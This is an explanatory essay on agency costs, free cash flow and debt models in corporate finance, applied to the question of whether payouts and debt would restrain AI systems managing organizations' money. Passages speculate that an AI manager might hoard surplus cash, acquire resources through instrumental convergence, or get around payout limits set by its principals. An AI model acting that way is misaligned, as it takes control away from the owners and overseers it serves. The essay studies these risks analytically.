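# Free cash flow, debt and mandatory payouts as limits on AI managers' control of retained resources

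## Surplus cash, managers and AI-run organizations

Free cash flow is the cash left in an organization after it has funded every project worth more than it costs. The financial economist Michael Jensen gave the term this meaning in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986). He argued that managers who hold such cash tend to spend it on making the organization bigger, at the expense of the people they work for, unless something obliges them to hand it over. Debt and compulsory dividends are the usual ways to do this. Jensen was writing about the human managers of large companies. Developers have since begun to let AI systems decide how small businesses spend their money, and officials in Delaware have proposed a law that would allow such a system to be a company's legal manager. The question is whether debt and compulsory dividends would also restrain an organization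 run by AI.

### Free cash flow and net present value

The definition depends on which projects count as good ones. Finance settles this with net present value, which is what a project's future receipts are worth today, minus what the project costs. If a project costs C now and brings in R₁ after one year, R₂ after two and so on, then

NPV = R₁/(1 + r) + R₂/(1 + r)² + … − C

where r is the cost of capital, the return that investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. A positive figure means that the project earns more than the investors could earn without it.

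A firm with 140 in cash and good projects that cost 80 has free cash flow of 60. Suppose its cost of capital is 10 percent and its best remaining project would turn the 60 into 63 after a year. That 63 is worth about 57.3 today, so the project has a net present value of about −2.7. The project would still increase sales and let the manager report a profit of 3, but shareholders could have had 66 by the end of the year if they had received the 60. Economists call such spending overinvestment. It can be hard to detect because it need not involve an accounting loss or dishonesty.

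Analysts often define "free cash flow" differently from Jensen, as cash from operations minus all capital spending. On that measure, a manager who puts the 60 into the bad project reports no free cash flow from it. In Jensen's sense, the 60 was free cash flow until the manager spent it, and the spending is the problem. The difference matters for any rule that ties a payout to a reported figure. Accounts don't record Jensen's quantity directly because it depends on forecasts of what each project will earn, which the manager usually makes.

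Jensen's main illustration was the American oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s. Its ten largest companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984, though the industry by then needed less refining capacity and less exploration. Managers kept exploring anyway, and the estimates Jensen cites value the resulting reserves at between under 60 and 90 cents for each dollar spent. Oil companies also bought businesses in other industries, with Mobil moving into retailing and Exxon into office equipment. The results were poor, which Jensen attributed partly to bad luck. A single industry that fits the theory is weak evidence for it, but the case shows why competition may fail to correct the waste. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, observes that managers whose existing assets bring in plenty of cash can squander it with little risk that the firm will fail.

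### Agency costs and bonding

The argument about surplus cash grew out of a more general account of delegation. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent authority to make some decisions. In a company, the shareholders are the principal and the manager is the agent. In a public agency, the principal may be a state or a legislature. When both sides pursue their own ends, the agent will not always decide as the principal would wish, a problem Jensen and Meckling extend to government bureaus, universities and cooperatives. This conflict creates three kinds of cost.

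Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on checking and restricting the agent, through audits, budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee that it will not harm the principal, or that the principal will be compensated if it does. The bond can be literal, as in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which allows a corporation to secure the fidelity of its officers "by bond or otherwise." The residual loss is the damage that remains despite monitoring and bonding. If nobody stops the bad project in the example, the residual loss is 2.7.

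Principals must weigh these costs against one another. Shareholders who would have to spend 4 on auditors to prevent a loss of 2.7 are better off accepting the loss. Jensen and Meckling argue that nobody can generally secure ideal decisions from an agent at zero cost. A restraint on managers can therefore be worth having even if it prevents only some of the waste, as long as it costs less than the waste it prevents.

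A bonding device binds a manager in advance to act for the principal, and four such devices can limit managers' control of surplus cash. Debt commits the organization to paying interest and principal. Jensen thought it a firmer promise than a dividend that managers can later cut, because unpaid lenders can go to bankruptcy court. Required dividends, which a law, company charter or state owner can impose, make managers distribute a set share of profit. Repeated fundraising keeps the organization short of its own cash, so managers must return to investors and justify each new plan. Expiring budgets, common in government, set a date after which an agency can no longer commit the money it has left.

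### Why a manager would keep the surplus

Human managers have several reasons to keep surplus cash and expand the firm. Paying cash out shrinks the resources they control, and with them their power. Their pay also tends to rise with sales, according to work by Kevin Murphy that Jensen cites. Companies that reward middle managers with promotion need new posts, which growth provides. Internal funding lets managers avoid the capital markets, where outsiders would examine their plans and might refuse to fund them. Retrenchment threatens the careers of people whose projects would be cut. Jensen also cites Gordon Donaldson's 1984 study of 12 large American companies, which concluded that their managers sought to maximize the purchasing power they controlled rather than the value of the firm.

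Much of this does not apply to an AI manager, meaning one or more AI systems that decide how an organization spends its money. An AI manager draws no salary and is not waiting for promotion. Two hypotheses suggest that it might still hold on to a surplus.

One argument is that an AI system with almost any goal has some reason to keep control of resources, because it can probably achieve more with money, computing power and staff than without them. Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it instrumental convergence. It applies to systems that plan ahead and have a goal that more resources would serve, even if they don't value money for its own sake. A system instructed to run a warehouse until Friday and then stop has little use for a reserve. The same reasoning can even favor a payout, because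 a manager that expects to need its investors again next year may do best to pay them this year.

The proxy hypothesis requires much less foresight. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare specifying the reward for an AI system to writing a contract. Neither can cover every case, so designers cannot be sure what a system is optimizing, even when it is clearly optimizing something. Owners want value, which is hard to measure, so they may train or instruct the system to maximize something they can count.

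What happens to the 60 depends on which stand-in they choose. An AI manager that maximizes growth would put it into the bad project, because that would raise sales. One that maximizes the bank balance would keep the 60 in the account, and might also underfund the good projects, since those take out 80 now and pay it back later. Only the first manager overinvests in Jensen's sense. A veto on wasteful projects would stop that overinvestment but wouldn't stop the second manager from hoarding cash, whereas a compulsory payout would take cash from both.

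PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that the startup Skyfall plans to buy a company and give an AI system real authority to double the company's revenue. An AI manager could meet that growth target while the company's value falls, if the extra sales cost too much to win. Skyfall's project was still a plan in July 2026, so it is evidence of what people may ask of an AI manager, not of how one behaves.

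Both accounts of retention remain hypotheses, and both assume that an AI manager's aims are stable enough to shape its spending over months. This assumption is disputed. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models behave as if they had consistent preferences, but also cite work that challenges this finding. A system without stable aims might waste money without consistently favoring any one use.

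In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies agency theory to AI systems and argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fall short when people cannot interpret an agent's decisions and the agent acts at unprecedented speed and scale. If he is right, limits on the cash itself deserve attention, because they depend less on anyone understanding the manager. Once a dividend has been paid out, an AI manager cannot spend it, whatever its aims. It is harder to say whether debt would restrain an AI manager, because debt works partly through what the manager stands to lose if the organization defaults, and it is unclear what an AI system would lose.

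### AI-run organizations in late 2026

Here, an AI-run organization is a firm or agency that people own or fund but in which AI managers make most of the spending decisions. The publicly reported examples are small trials set up by people. The best known is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders of the startup Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to Luna, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude model. They told it to make a profit. After about four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. HurumoAI, a software startup, has a journalist as chief executive, an AI agent as his co-chief, and AI agents in most other posts. It had not yet earned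 anything when Rock-Torcivia wrote about it in May in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (2026).

Neither business has any free cash flow, according to these accounts. Rent on the shop is $270,000 over the full lease, well above the sum Luna received, so unless trade improves, someone will have to put in more money or close the shop. The venture is therefore in roughly the position that repeated fundraising is meant to create, but because of losses rather than by design. The trials so far also provide little evidence of what an AI manager would do with money it did not need.

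Company law keeps people formally in charge of most larger firms. Delaware's law matters most because more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 have their legal home there, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. The state's corporation statute puts a company's affairs under the direction of a board and requires each director to be "a natural person," meaning a human being. California and Nevada have the same rule, according to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*. Daeenabi, in the *Hastings Law Journal*, argues for changing the law to give corporations the option of AI directors.

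The Delaware section on officers contains no matching requirement, but it does not expressly authorize software to hold an office either. A human board could still let an AI system make most of the day-to-day spending decisions and reserve formal acts, such as declaring dividends, for itself. The board would then legally decide whether the 60 goes to shareholders, but it might depend on the AI manager to tell it that the good projects cost 80 and not 140.

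The natural-person rule applies to the boards of corporations, and other legal forms may leave more room. Arab48's *ولاية ديلاوير الأميركيّة تدرس الاعتراف بشركات يديرها الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) mentions a 2023 paper in *Science* which found that the laws of several American states do not expressly forbid AI systems to manage companies, which could allow what some legal scholars call algorithmic corporations. Delaware's proposal builds on that paper. It would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company" managed by an AI agent, with capital supplied by a single member, either a person or another company. The company could own assets, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) explains that it would need no directors or employees, and that a committee of state officials would control admission to a temporary test scheme. In late November 2026 the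 draft was still waiting for the legislature to return in January.

The draft's main financial duty encourages keeping money in the company. According to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, the member is not liable for the company's debts unless it fails to keep the company adequately capitalized or uses it to break the law or commit fraud. The duty protects customers and creditors from a company with nothing left to pay them. It also gives the member a reason to leave extra cash under the AI manager's control, because a member who takes out too much could become liable for the debts. A rule that forced the company to pay out free cash flow would protect the member from the manager, but it could require paying out the same 60 that the capitalization duty requires the company to keep.

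The proposal may change or fail. Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that it has no overarching plan for dealing with the harm such companies might do. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports that the committee's chair has demanded documents from the governor's administration.

Suppose, though, that an AI-run organization someday earns more than it can use well, as the oil companies did. Would debt, a required dividend, a regular need to raise money from investors or an expiring budget make its AI manager give up the surplus? If the manager's aims favored keeping the money, how could it get around these limits?

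## Models of debt as a limit on expansion

A manager who expects a surplus of 60 every year could promise shareholders a higher dividend, but Jensen preferred debt because lenders can enforce their claim. If the firm borrows 600 at 10 percent interest to buy back shares, it owes its lenders 60 a year. Cutting a dividend would break no contract, and the only consequence for the manager would probably be a lower share price.

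Jensen's claim covers only debt issued "without retention of the proceeds of the issue," because a manager who borrowed 600 and kept it would have more money to waste than before. When the proceeds fund a buyback, shareholders receive the value of the future surpluses at once, and the manager has to pay the interest out of each year's cash. Jensen also expected the threat of default to help managers overcome resistance inside the firm to closing plants and cancelling projects.

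He argued that debt helps most in firms with large cash flows and poor growth prospects, and above all in firms that need to shrink. A fast-growing firm with many profitable projects has no free cash flow for lenders to take, and its regular fundraising already exposes its plans to investors. Later evidence is consistent with this. Jung, Kim and Stulz, in *Investment Opportunities, Managerial Discretion, and the Security Issue Decision*, found that firms with good investment opportunities are more likely to issue shares than debt, and that their assets grow substantially afterwards. The stock market reacted more strongly when firms without such opportunities issued shares. Since firms choose their own financing, these findings don't show that debt would have stopped any of them from wasting money.

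Jensen accepted that debt has costs and that a firm should stop borrowing when the cost of a little more debt equals the benefit, but he didn't formally model either one. Four models published between 1982 and 1996 include both. They make different assumptions about what managers want, and in one of them debt makes the manager invest more.

### Grossman and Hart: debt against perquisites

*Corporate Financial Structure and Managerial Incentives* (Grossman and Hart, 1982) presents the first model, which came before Jensen's article. The manager in it wants perquisites, meaning personal benefits bought with the firm's money, rather than a larger firm. Investors can see how much the firm has raised and how much of it is debt, but not how much the manager invests.

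Whether a firm is financed by shares or debt can affect what its manager does with the money. Suppose a firm in a competitive market has one worthwhile plan, which costs $100 and brings in receipts worth exactly $100. If shareholders supplied the money, the manager could cancel the plan and spend the $100 privately. The shares would become worthless, but the firm would have no debt to default on. If lenders supplied the $100, choosing anything other than this plan would bankrupt the firm.

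The full model adds luck. The firm raises V, the manager invests I and keeps V − I for perquisites, and the investment brings in g(I) + s, where s is a random amount that averages zero. The firm goes bankrupt if these receipts fall short of the debt D, and the manager then loses the perquisites. The manager therefore chooses I to maximize

U(V − I) × Pr(g(I) + s ≥ D)

where U is the manager's utility. Every unit invested leaves less to enjoy but improves the chance of keeping it. If bankruptcy were impossible, the second term would always equal one and the manager would invest nothing. Investors would foresee this and refuse to put up any money.

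Debt helps the manager as well as the investors. Investors who understand the manager's preferences can work out how much the manager will invest at each level of debt, and they pay more for the firm's securities when they expect more investment. A manager who wants to raise money may therefore choose to take on debt. Grossman and Hart compare this to a defendant who posts bail. The judge need not know whether the defendant is honest, because any defendant who flees loses the bail.

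Their appendix considers a case where investing I brings in √I and investors require no interest. The best investment is then 1/4, which brings in 1/2. If luck plays no part, the manager borrows 1/2, invests 1/4 and keeps the other 1/4 as perquisites. Investing less would bankrupt the firm, and investing more would only reduce the perquisites. The manager therefore invests the efficient amount, and the firm doesn't need shareholders.

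The result is weaker when profits depend partly on luck. If the manager's utility is the square root of consumption and the range of possible profits is wide enough, investment falls from 1/4 to 1/16, even though the average return on each level of investment is unchanged. More generally, the manager in this model always invests less than investors would want if they could see the decision. Investing slightly less than the efficient level loses almost no value, and the manager needs so much less debt to convince investors of the smaller plan that the lower risk of bankruptcy leaves the manager better off.

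This is good support for the idea that debt can act as a bonding device, but it doesn't support Jensen's claim that debt limits expansion. Here, debt corrects a manager's tendency to invest too little. For a given amount of money raised, more debt leads the manager to invest more of it, so the same loan could make matters worse if the manager tended to expand too much.

The model also depends on what outsiders can observe after the investment. In a comment published with the chapter, Hayne Leland pointed out that if everyone could see the firm's later value, the manager could promise to resign should that value fall below a target. That promise would give the same incentive without the costs of bankruptcy. Debt has an advantage when only the manager knows the true value, because outsiders can still see whether the firm repaid its lenders.

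### Stulz: the same payment in good years and bad

René Stulz's *Managerial Discretion and Optimal Financing Policies* (1990) is closer to Jensen. In its model, the manager values investment for its own sake and spends all available cash, while shareholders see neither the cash flow nor the projects. The manager would always ask for more money, so shareholders learn nothing from a request, even when the firm really is short of cash for good projects.

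Debt reduces what the manager can spend each year. *Debt and Seniority* (Hart and Moore, 1994) describes Stulz's model as one in which a large payment due soon makes managers give up funds, but a default breaks up the firm wastefully and destroys its investment opportunities. Even a payment the firm can always meet has a drawback, which a small example with made-up numbers can isolate.

Suppose a firm has cash of 60 with probability p and 140 otherwise. Its good projects can absorb up to 80 and yield a net gain of 0.25 per unit spent. Each unit spent beyond 80 loses 0.4. The manager spends everything the firm holds and cannot raise more. The shareholders set a debt payment F, between 0 and 60, before anyone knows how much cash will come in.

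In a bad year the manager has 60 − F to spend, so good projects go short by 20 + F and the firm forgoes 0.25 on each missing unit. In a good year the manager has 140 − F, which is 60 − F more than the good projects need, and each excess unit loses 0.4. The expected loss, compared with funding every good project and nothing else, is

L(F) = 0.25p(20 + F) + 0.4(1 − p)(60 − F)

If good and bad years are equally likely, the expected loss is 14.5 without debt and 10 with a payment of 60. Debt lowers the total but shifts some of the loss from good years to bad ones. Without debt, 12 of the expected loss comes from waste and 2.5 from missed projects. With the payment, all of it comes from missed projects.

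| Probability of a bad year | Expected loss with no debt | Expected loss with a payment of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 14.5 | 10 |
| 0.615 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 9.75 | 15 |

Each extra unit of debt adds 0.25p to the expected loss from missed projects and removes 0.4(1 − p) from the expected waste. These amounts are equal when p is about 0.615. If bad years are more likely than that, the shareholders should use no debt, and they might do better to give the manager more money in advance. With p at 0.75, an extra 20 would let the firm fund all its good projects in a bad year, and the expected loss would fall from 9.75 to 8 despite the additional waste in good years.

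The case for debt also depends on how bad the waste is. In the opening example of this subject, a surplus of 60 lost only about 2.7 in a poor project, or 0.045 per unit. Using 0.045 instead of 0.4 cuts the critical probability from 0.615 to about 0.15. If the manager's extra projects return only slightly less than the market, shareholders need to be fairly sure of a surplus before they commit the firm to paying it out.

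Raising F above 60 wouldn't help in this example, even if default cost nothing. The firm would have no more cash to give up in a bad year, and in a good year the payment would start to cut into the first 80, which the manager would have spent well. A payment that varied with the firm's needs, taking 60 in good years and nothing in bad ones, would leave an expected loss of only 2.5 when the two are equally likely. The difference between 2.5 and 10 arises because the payment is fixed in advance, so the lenders collect 60 whether the next unit of cash would have gone to a good project or a bad one.

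Shareholders in the example know the odds, but *Managerial discretion and optimal financing policies with cash flow uncertainty* extends Stulz's model to shareholders who are unsure of the firm's average cash flow. Debt is then a poor way for them to limit how much cash the manager can misuse, and the model predicts that firms will borrow less as uncertainty about their earnings grows.

### Hart and Moore: borrowing against existing assets

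The example also assumed that the manager couldn't raise more money. Otherwise, a payment of 60 might not restrain the manager, who could pay the lenders and borrow the 60 back from somebody else. Hart and Moore study this problem. In their model, the manager will undertake any new project that can be funded, however bad, and no affordable bonus would change that.

In this model, by the time the manager wants to invest, investors can see what the firm's existing assets will earn, what the project costs and what it will bring in. A court cannot verify any of these figures, so it could not enforce a rule in the company's charter that allowed only profitable projects, or one that required the firm to pay out all its earnings. Lenders can still refuse a loan based on what they see.

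Suppose that interest rates are zero and a firm's existing assets bring in 10 now and 100 later. The manager wants a project that costs 50 now and will bring in only 30 later. The firm already has 10, so it has to raise 40. If it has no debt, a new lender will provide the 40 even though the project is bad, because the firm can repay the loan from its later receipts of 130. The shareholders bear the project's entire loss of 20.

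Now suppose that the founders had already issued long-term debt of 110, with a right to payment before any later lender. Of the 130, only 20 would remain for the new lender, who would refuse to advance 40. A good project that brought in 60 would raise the later receipts to 160. That would leave 50 after the old debt, so the new lender would agree. In general, if y₁ and y₂ are what the existing assets bring in now and later, i is the cost of the project, r is its return and d is the long-term debt, the manager can invest only if

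y₁ + y₂ + r − d ≥ i

When d equals y₁ + y₂, existing creditors have a claim on everything the old assets will earn, so the manager can offer a new lender only what the project itself will earn. The condition then becomes r ≥ i, and the manager can fund good projects but not bad ones.

This works only if the old debt is senior, meaning its holders have the right to be paid first. If the manager could give a new lender first claim instead, that lender could safely lend 40 against receipts of 130. The old creditors would then get 90 of the 110 they had been promised. Seniority prevents the manager from funding something new with assets already pledged to the old creditors.

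The debt also has to be long-term. Hart and Moore assume that the firm's current earnings can never cover the project's cost, so there is no free cash flow for a short-term payment to remove. A debt of 110 due now would also block the bad project, but the firm would have to raise the money at once by borrowing against later receipts. If lenders expected those receipts to be 60 instead of 100, they would lend too little and the firm would default. In the model, default means liquidation, which destroys value because the firm is worth more in operation. The best amount of short-term debt under these assumptions is therefore zero. Payments due soon are useful in Jensen's firm because it already has cash in hand. Both kinds of debt are hard claims, payments that a manager cannot postpone without risking loss of control, but short-term debt restricts the use of cash in hand, while long-term debt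 restricts how much the firm can raise against later receipts.

Long-term debt no longer works perfectly once the earnings of the old assets are uncertain. Suppose the old assets earn a total of either 70 or 150, with equal probability. The project still costs 50 and brings in either 30 or 60, also with equal probability and independently of the old assets. The founders must choose the amount of debt before they know either outcome.

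With debt of 110, the firm cannot finance the good project when the old assets do badly, but it can finance the bad one when they do well, for an average loss of 2.5. With no debt, the average loss would be 5, because the manager would always invest. Debt of 140 gives the best result, an average gain of 2.5, because it stops the bad project in both cases and allows the good one when the old assets do well. Accepting exactly the good projects would gain 5 on average. The firm loses the other 2.5 to debt overhang, in which a firm passes up a good project because existing creditors would take most of its value.

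Hart and Moore's general rule is to set the debt so that the project the manager can only just finance breaks even on average. If the old assets are certain to earn one unit more, the debt should rise by one unit, because the manager would otherwise have one more unit to offer new lenders. The debt should also rise if new projects become less profitable. When the old assets' earnings are very uncertain compared with those of new projects, a lender's willingness to lend reveals little about the project. The founders may then do best with no debt if new projects are usually good, or with enough debt to block all new projects if they are usually bad.

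More elaborate contracts can do better. When a project's return is certain but its cost is not, Hart and Moore find that the manager should have a limited right to take on new debt that is repaid before a very large existing debt. This works like an overdraft that covers the project when it is cheap but not when it is expensive. Loan covenants often set such limits. The founders still have to choose the limit before the project appears.

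The model's strongest assumption is that nothing can persuade the manager to decline a project. If the private benefits of expansion were modest, shareholders could pay the manager to give them up. Hu, Yang and Zhu (2025) cite an estimate from 12,652 firms in 14 countries that puts managers' private benefits at 2.6 percent of free cash flow in the median firm and 4.4 percent on average. These figures make the assumption look extreme for many human managers. But they don't measure shareholders' losses, which may be large even when the manager's private benefit is small, if nobody offers the manager a better deal to decline the project.

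A second assumption is that creditors never renegotiate. If they could renegotiate at no cost, owners could load the firm with unlimited debt and make the manager ask permission for every project, and creditors would agree to the good ones. Hart and Moore think such renegotiation is unrealistic for a company with many small creditors. Each would prefer that the others forgive part of the debt, and few would know enough to judge the project. Because the contract is hard to change, it is a credible limit on the manager, but it also blocks good projects that nobody foresaw.

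The founders' debt must also apply to the new project. Hart and Moore rule out setting up the project as a separate business whose lenders could judge it on its own merits. One of their reasons is that a manager in charge of both businesses could shift profits between them through the prices they charge each other, so the new business's lenders could not tell how much of its profit it had earned itself.

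### Zwiebel: why a manager would choose debt

In Hart and Moore's model, either a founder about to sell the firm or a manager facing a hostile takeover chooses the firm's debt, and does so only once. Real managers usually make financing decisions themselves, year after year, so one who liked expansion might be expected to repay the debt as soon as possible and never borrow again.

*Dynamic Capital Structure under Managerial Entrenchment* (Zwiebel, 1996) models a manager who wants to expand the firm but also wants to keep the job. The manager is partly entrenched, so outsiders can take control, but not easily. Investors cannot rely on a promise of restraint alone, because the manager will be tempted to break it when the next project appears. Debt makes the promise credible by making future expansion riskier for the manager. Debt also makes the firm efficient enough to discourage a challenger.

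The manager repeats this choice every period, weighing the pleasure of expansion against the risk of losing control. The amount and maturity of the debt therefore depend on the available investment opportunities, and the manager chooses debt and dividends together. Unlike the founder in Hart and Moore's model, this manager does not aim to maximize the firm's value and accepts only as much restraint as is needed to stay in charge, so the reason to borrow would fade if the threat of a challenge did.

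A later paper also titled *Dynamic Capital Structure under Managerial Entrenchment*, by Morellec, Nikolov and Schurhoff, supports that reading. It models managers who control financing and dividends but whom shareholders can remove at a cost. Entrenched managers in the model issue less debt than would be best for shareholders and adjust it less often. Debt may therefore be least effective at restraining the managers who most need it when managers choose how much debt to issue.

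Wang (2011), in *When Managers Can't Commit*, raises a different problem with voluntary debt by making the manager in Zwiebel's model partly irreplaceable. A creditor who would lose money if a capable manager left has a reason to ease the terms of the loan instead of enforcing them. Investors expect this, so they no longer treat the loan as assurance that the manager will limit expansion. In Wang's version, only less capable managers can use debt to avoid a takeover, because creditors lose less by enforcing the contract against them.

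## Models and evidence on default as a transfer of control

Debt limits a manager only when the manager would lose more by defaulting than by paying. A manager who owes lenders 60 and has 60 in the bank can pay them or keep the money. In Grossman and Hart's model, the manager pays because bankruptcy would end the perquisites. If missing a payment had no serious consequences, the manager could put the 60 into the bad project instead.

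Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, distinguishes liquidity default, in which the firm has run out of cash, from strategic default, in which the firm could pay but the manager expects to do better by refusing and renegotiating. Strategic default is the main concern in a firm with free cash flow, because the firm has the money to pay. A lender can respond by taking control, refusing to lend again or seizing assets.

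### Giving creditors control

A 1992 model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton starts from the fact that no contract can cover every decision a firm will face, though it can settle who will decide. *Financial Contracting* (Hart 2001) illustrates this with a project that the firm might close early. The manager gets a private benefit worth 100 from continuing the project, but would receive 10 percent of any money saved by closing it. The investor cares only about money and would receive the other 90 percent.

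If closure would save 200, the firm should close the project, because the saving exceeds the private benefit. A manager in charge would refuse because they would receive only 20. If closure would save 80, the project should continue, but an investor in charge would close it to collect 72.

Bargaining can correct the first mistake more easily than the second. When closure saves 200, the investor can offer the manager between 80 and 180 to agree to it. When closure saves 80, the manager would gain from paying the investor up to 92 to keep the project open, and the investor would accept 72. But a manager with no savings cannot pay that.

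Aghion and Bolton propose giving the investor control when pursuing cash alone would do little harm. The manager keeps control otherwise, provided the investor can still expect to recover the investment. Ordinary debt works roughly like this, because lenders gain rights over the firm only when it defaults. Debt can also discipline the manager before any default. If losing control were the only consequence of default, a manager would make a payment of 60 if they valued control at 100, but not if they valued it at 40.

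The argument doesn't require the manager to enjoy private benefits. Bolton recalls that in the first version of the model, the entrepreneur was simply more optimistic than the investor about risky projects. He and Aghion dropped this assumption on other economists' advice, but like private benefits, it gave lenders a reason to want control in bad times.

The model doesn't establish that investors should always take over after poor results. Hart gives the example of a founder who suits a start-up but is the wrong person to run it once it succeeds, in which case control should pass to the investor in good times. He suggests that effort may explain why investors usually take over in bad times, since entrepreneurs have little reason to work for success if it leads to their dismissal. Yerramilli (2011) offers another model in which it can be best for managers to keep control only after good performance.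 Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, shows that Aghion and Bolton's main result on contingent control needs an additional condition.

Venture capital contracts tend to transfer control to investors when a company does badly. Hart reports a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of 213 investments in 119 companies by 14 venture capital partnerships. Some contracts gave investors control of the board or the votes if earnings or net worth fell below a set level. Investors had full control of companies that performed badly and gave up most of their control rights in those that performed very well. The terms alone don't show whether the threat of losing control changed anyone's behavior. They would also do little to prevent waste in a mature, profitable company, because its earnings could stay above the set level for years while its manager overinvested.

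### Refusing to lend again

Lending is harder when the lender cannot see what a firm earned, because the manager can report a bad year and keep the money. *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) studies investors who commit to stop funding a firm that performs poorly. A firm that repays its old loans can get the new ones it needs to continue.

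Suppose a firm needs a new loan to stay in business another year. If that year is worth 80 to the manager, the manager will pay 60 now to obtain it. If it is worth only 40, the manager will keep the 60 and let the firm close.

Competitors can exploit this arrangement. If investors will abandon a firm after one poor year, a rival can gain by causing one, for example by cutting prices. Bolton and Scharfstein find that the best contract is therefore more lenient than it would be without this threat, which weakens the manager's incentives somewhat.

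In Jensen's firms, a manager with plenty of free cash flow may not need the next loan, and keeping this year's 60 helps to pay for next year without one. Refusing to lend therefore works best against firms that are short of cash, where Jensen saw less need for debt.

### Bargaining the debt down

The threat to seize assets works even if the firm never needs to borrow again, but its strength depends on how much the assets are worth to someone else. Hart and Moore (1998), in *Default and Renegotiation*, assume that a manager can divert all the cash a project earns, but not the physical assets that earn it. Courts again cannot verify the earnings, and the manager can lose nothing worse than the assets. After a default, the lender can sell them or negotiate.

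Suppose a firm owes its lender 100. Its future income will be 100 if its manager stays, but its assets would sell for only 60 in a liquidation. The lender will reject any offer below 60, and the manager will not pay more than the 100 the firm will bring in. Any settlement between those figures leaves both sides at least as well off as liquidation would.

A manager able to make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer would pay 60 and avoid paying the other 40. A lender able to make that offer would collect the full 100. If each is equally likely to make it, they settle on 80. A manager who expects to settle for 80 will pay a debt of 70 in full but default on a debt of 100, so raising the debt above 80 gets the lender nothing more.

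This range assumes that the manager has enough cash to pay the settlement. The lender cannot rely on a promise to pay later, because the manager could default again, and in the model the assets are worthless by then. Hart and Moore's formula gives the following settlements for different amounts of cash:

| Manager's cash | Settlement if the manager makes the final offer | Settlement if the lender makes the final offer |
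|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 60 | 80 |
| 100 | 60 | 100 |

A manager with no cash cannot stop the lender from liquidating the whole firm, which destroys 40 of value. If the manager has 50 in cash, a lender who makes the final offer takes all of it and sells half the assets for 30. The manager keeps the other half, which will bring in 50, and so is no worse off than if they had refused the offer and kept the cash.

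The cash in the table sits in a private account that the lender cannot seize. A manager who fears default therefore has a reason to build up such a reserve, and this is not always wasteful. In one of Hart and Moore's examples, the lender advances 3 more than the project needs in exchange for a larger claim later. The extra cash reduces the share of the assets that the firm must liquidate in a bad year from one-half to one-third. Jensen wanted firms to borrow without keeping the proceeds, which removes both the temptation to waste the cash and the protection it provides against liquidation.

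Managers can also bargain by threatening to leave. *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore 1991, journal version 1994) models a project that earns more with the manager's skills than without them. Under its bargaining rules, the lender can expect the larger of the liquidation value and half of what the project would earn if it continued. For the firm above, these are 60 and 50, so the lender can expect 60. If the firm's assets would fetch only 30, the lender could expect 50.

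The manager can threaten to leave every year. Suppose a project earns 10 a year and its assets have no resale value. The manager can credibly promise to pay 8 this year but not 8 next year as well, because when next year begins, the manager can threaten to leave and bargain the payment down to 5.

Assets that others can use strengthen the lender's position. In a three-year example, the project earns 10 a year, and the manager can credibly promise at most 5 a year if the assets could earn 4 elsewhere, or 6 if they could earn 6. Even then, debt leaves the manager with 4 of every 10. Jensen's lenders could collect an entire surplus only if the assets were worth nearly as much under someone else's control, as an oil field might be. They would have more trouble collecting from a firm whose value lay mainly in what its manager knew. If the manager could divert the assets as well as the cash, the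 lender would have no leverage.

Replacing the manager can narrow the range without breaking up the firm. If the firm above would be worth 95 under a successor, the lender would refuse any settlement below 95.

Another defense is to make renegotiation difficult. Bolton describes a 1996 model in which he and David Scharfstein show that borrowing from many creditors discourages strategic default. Berglof and von Thadden, in *Short-Term Versus Long-Term Interests*, reach a similar result by giving short-term and long-term claims to different investors. But dispersed creditors also find it harder to help a firm that has really run out of cash. Bolton and Scharfstein therefore recommend debt that is easy to restructure when liquidity defaults are likely and hard to restructure otherwise.

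Bolton cites Michael Roberts and Amir Sufi's finding that borrowers and lenders renegotiate over 90 percent of long-term corporate debt before it matures. An assumption that creditors will never renegotiate therefore seems unrealistic for most corporate loans. But most of these renegotiations don't follow a default, so the figure is weak evidence of how often managers force lenders to accept less.

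### The legal process after default

The law affects how much a lender can recover and how soon. Loan contracts commonly allow the lender to accelerate the debt after a default, which makes the whole balance due at once. A firm that misses an interest payment of 60 on a loan of 600 may have to repay the full 600 immediately. Cross-default clauses can let its other lenders demand repayment too.

A secured lender has a claim on particular assets, known as collateral. American state law generally lets that lender take collateral other than land, such as equipment and inventory, without going to court if there is no breach of the peace. The lender must then sell it in a commercially reasonable way. An unsecured lender normally has to win a judgment before collecting from the firm's property.

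Lenders can also ask a court to appoint a receiver, an independent person who takes charge of certain property or the whole business. The receiver may run the business or sell it, and the old managers lose authority over whatever the receiver controls. Receivership comes closest to the transfer of control in Aghion and Bolton's model.

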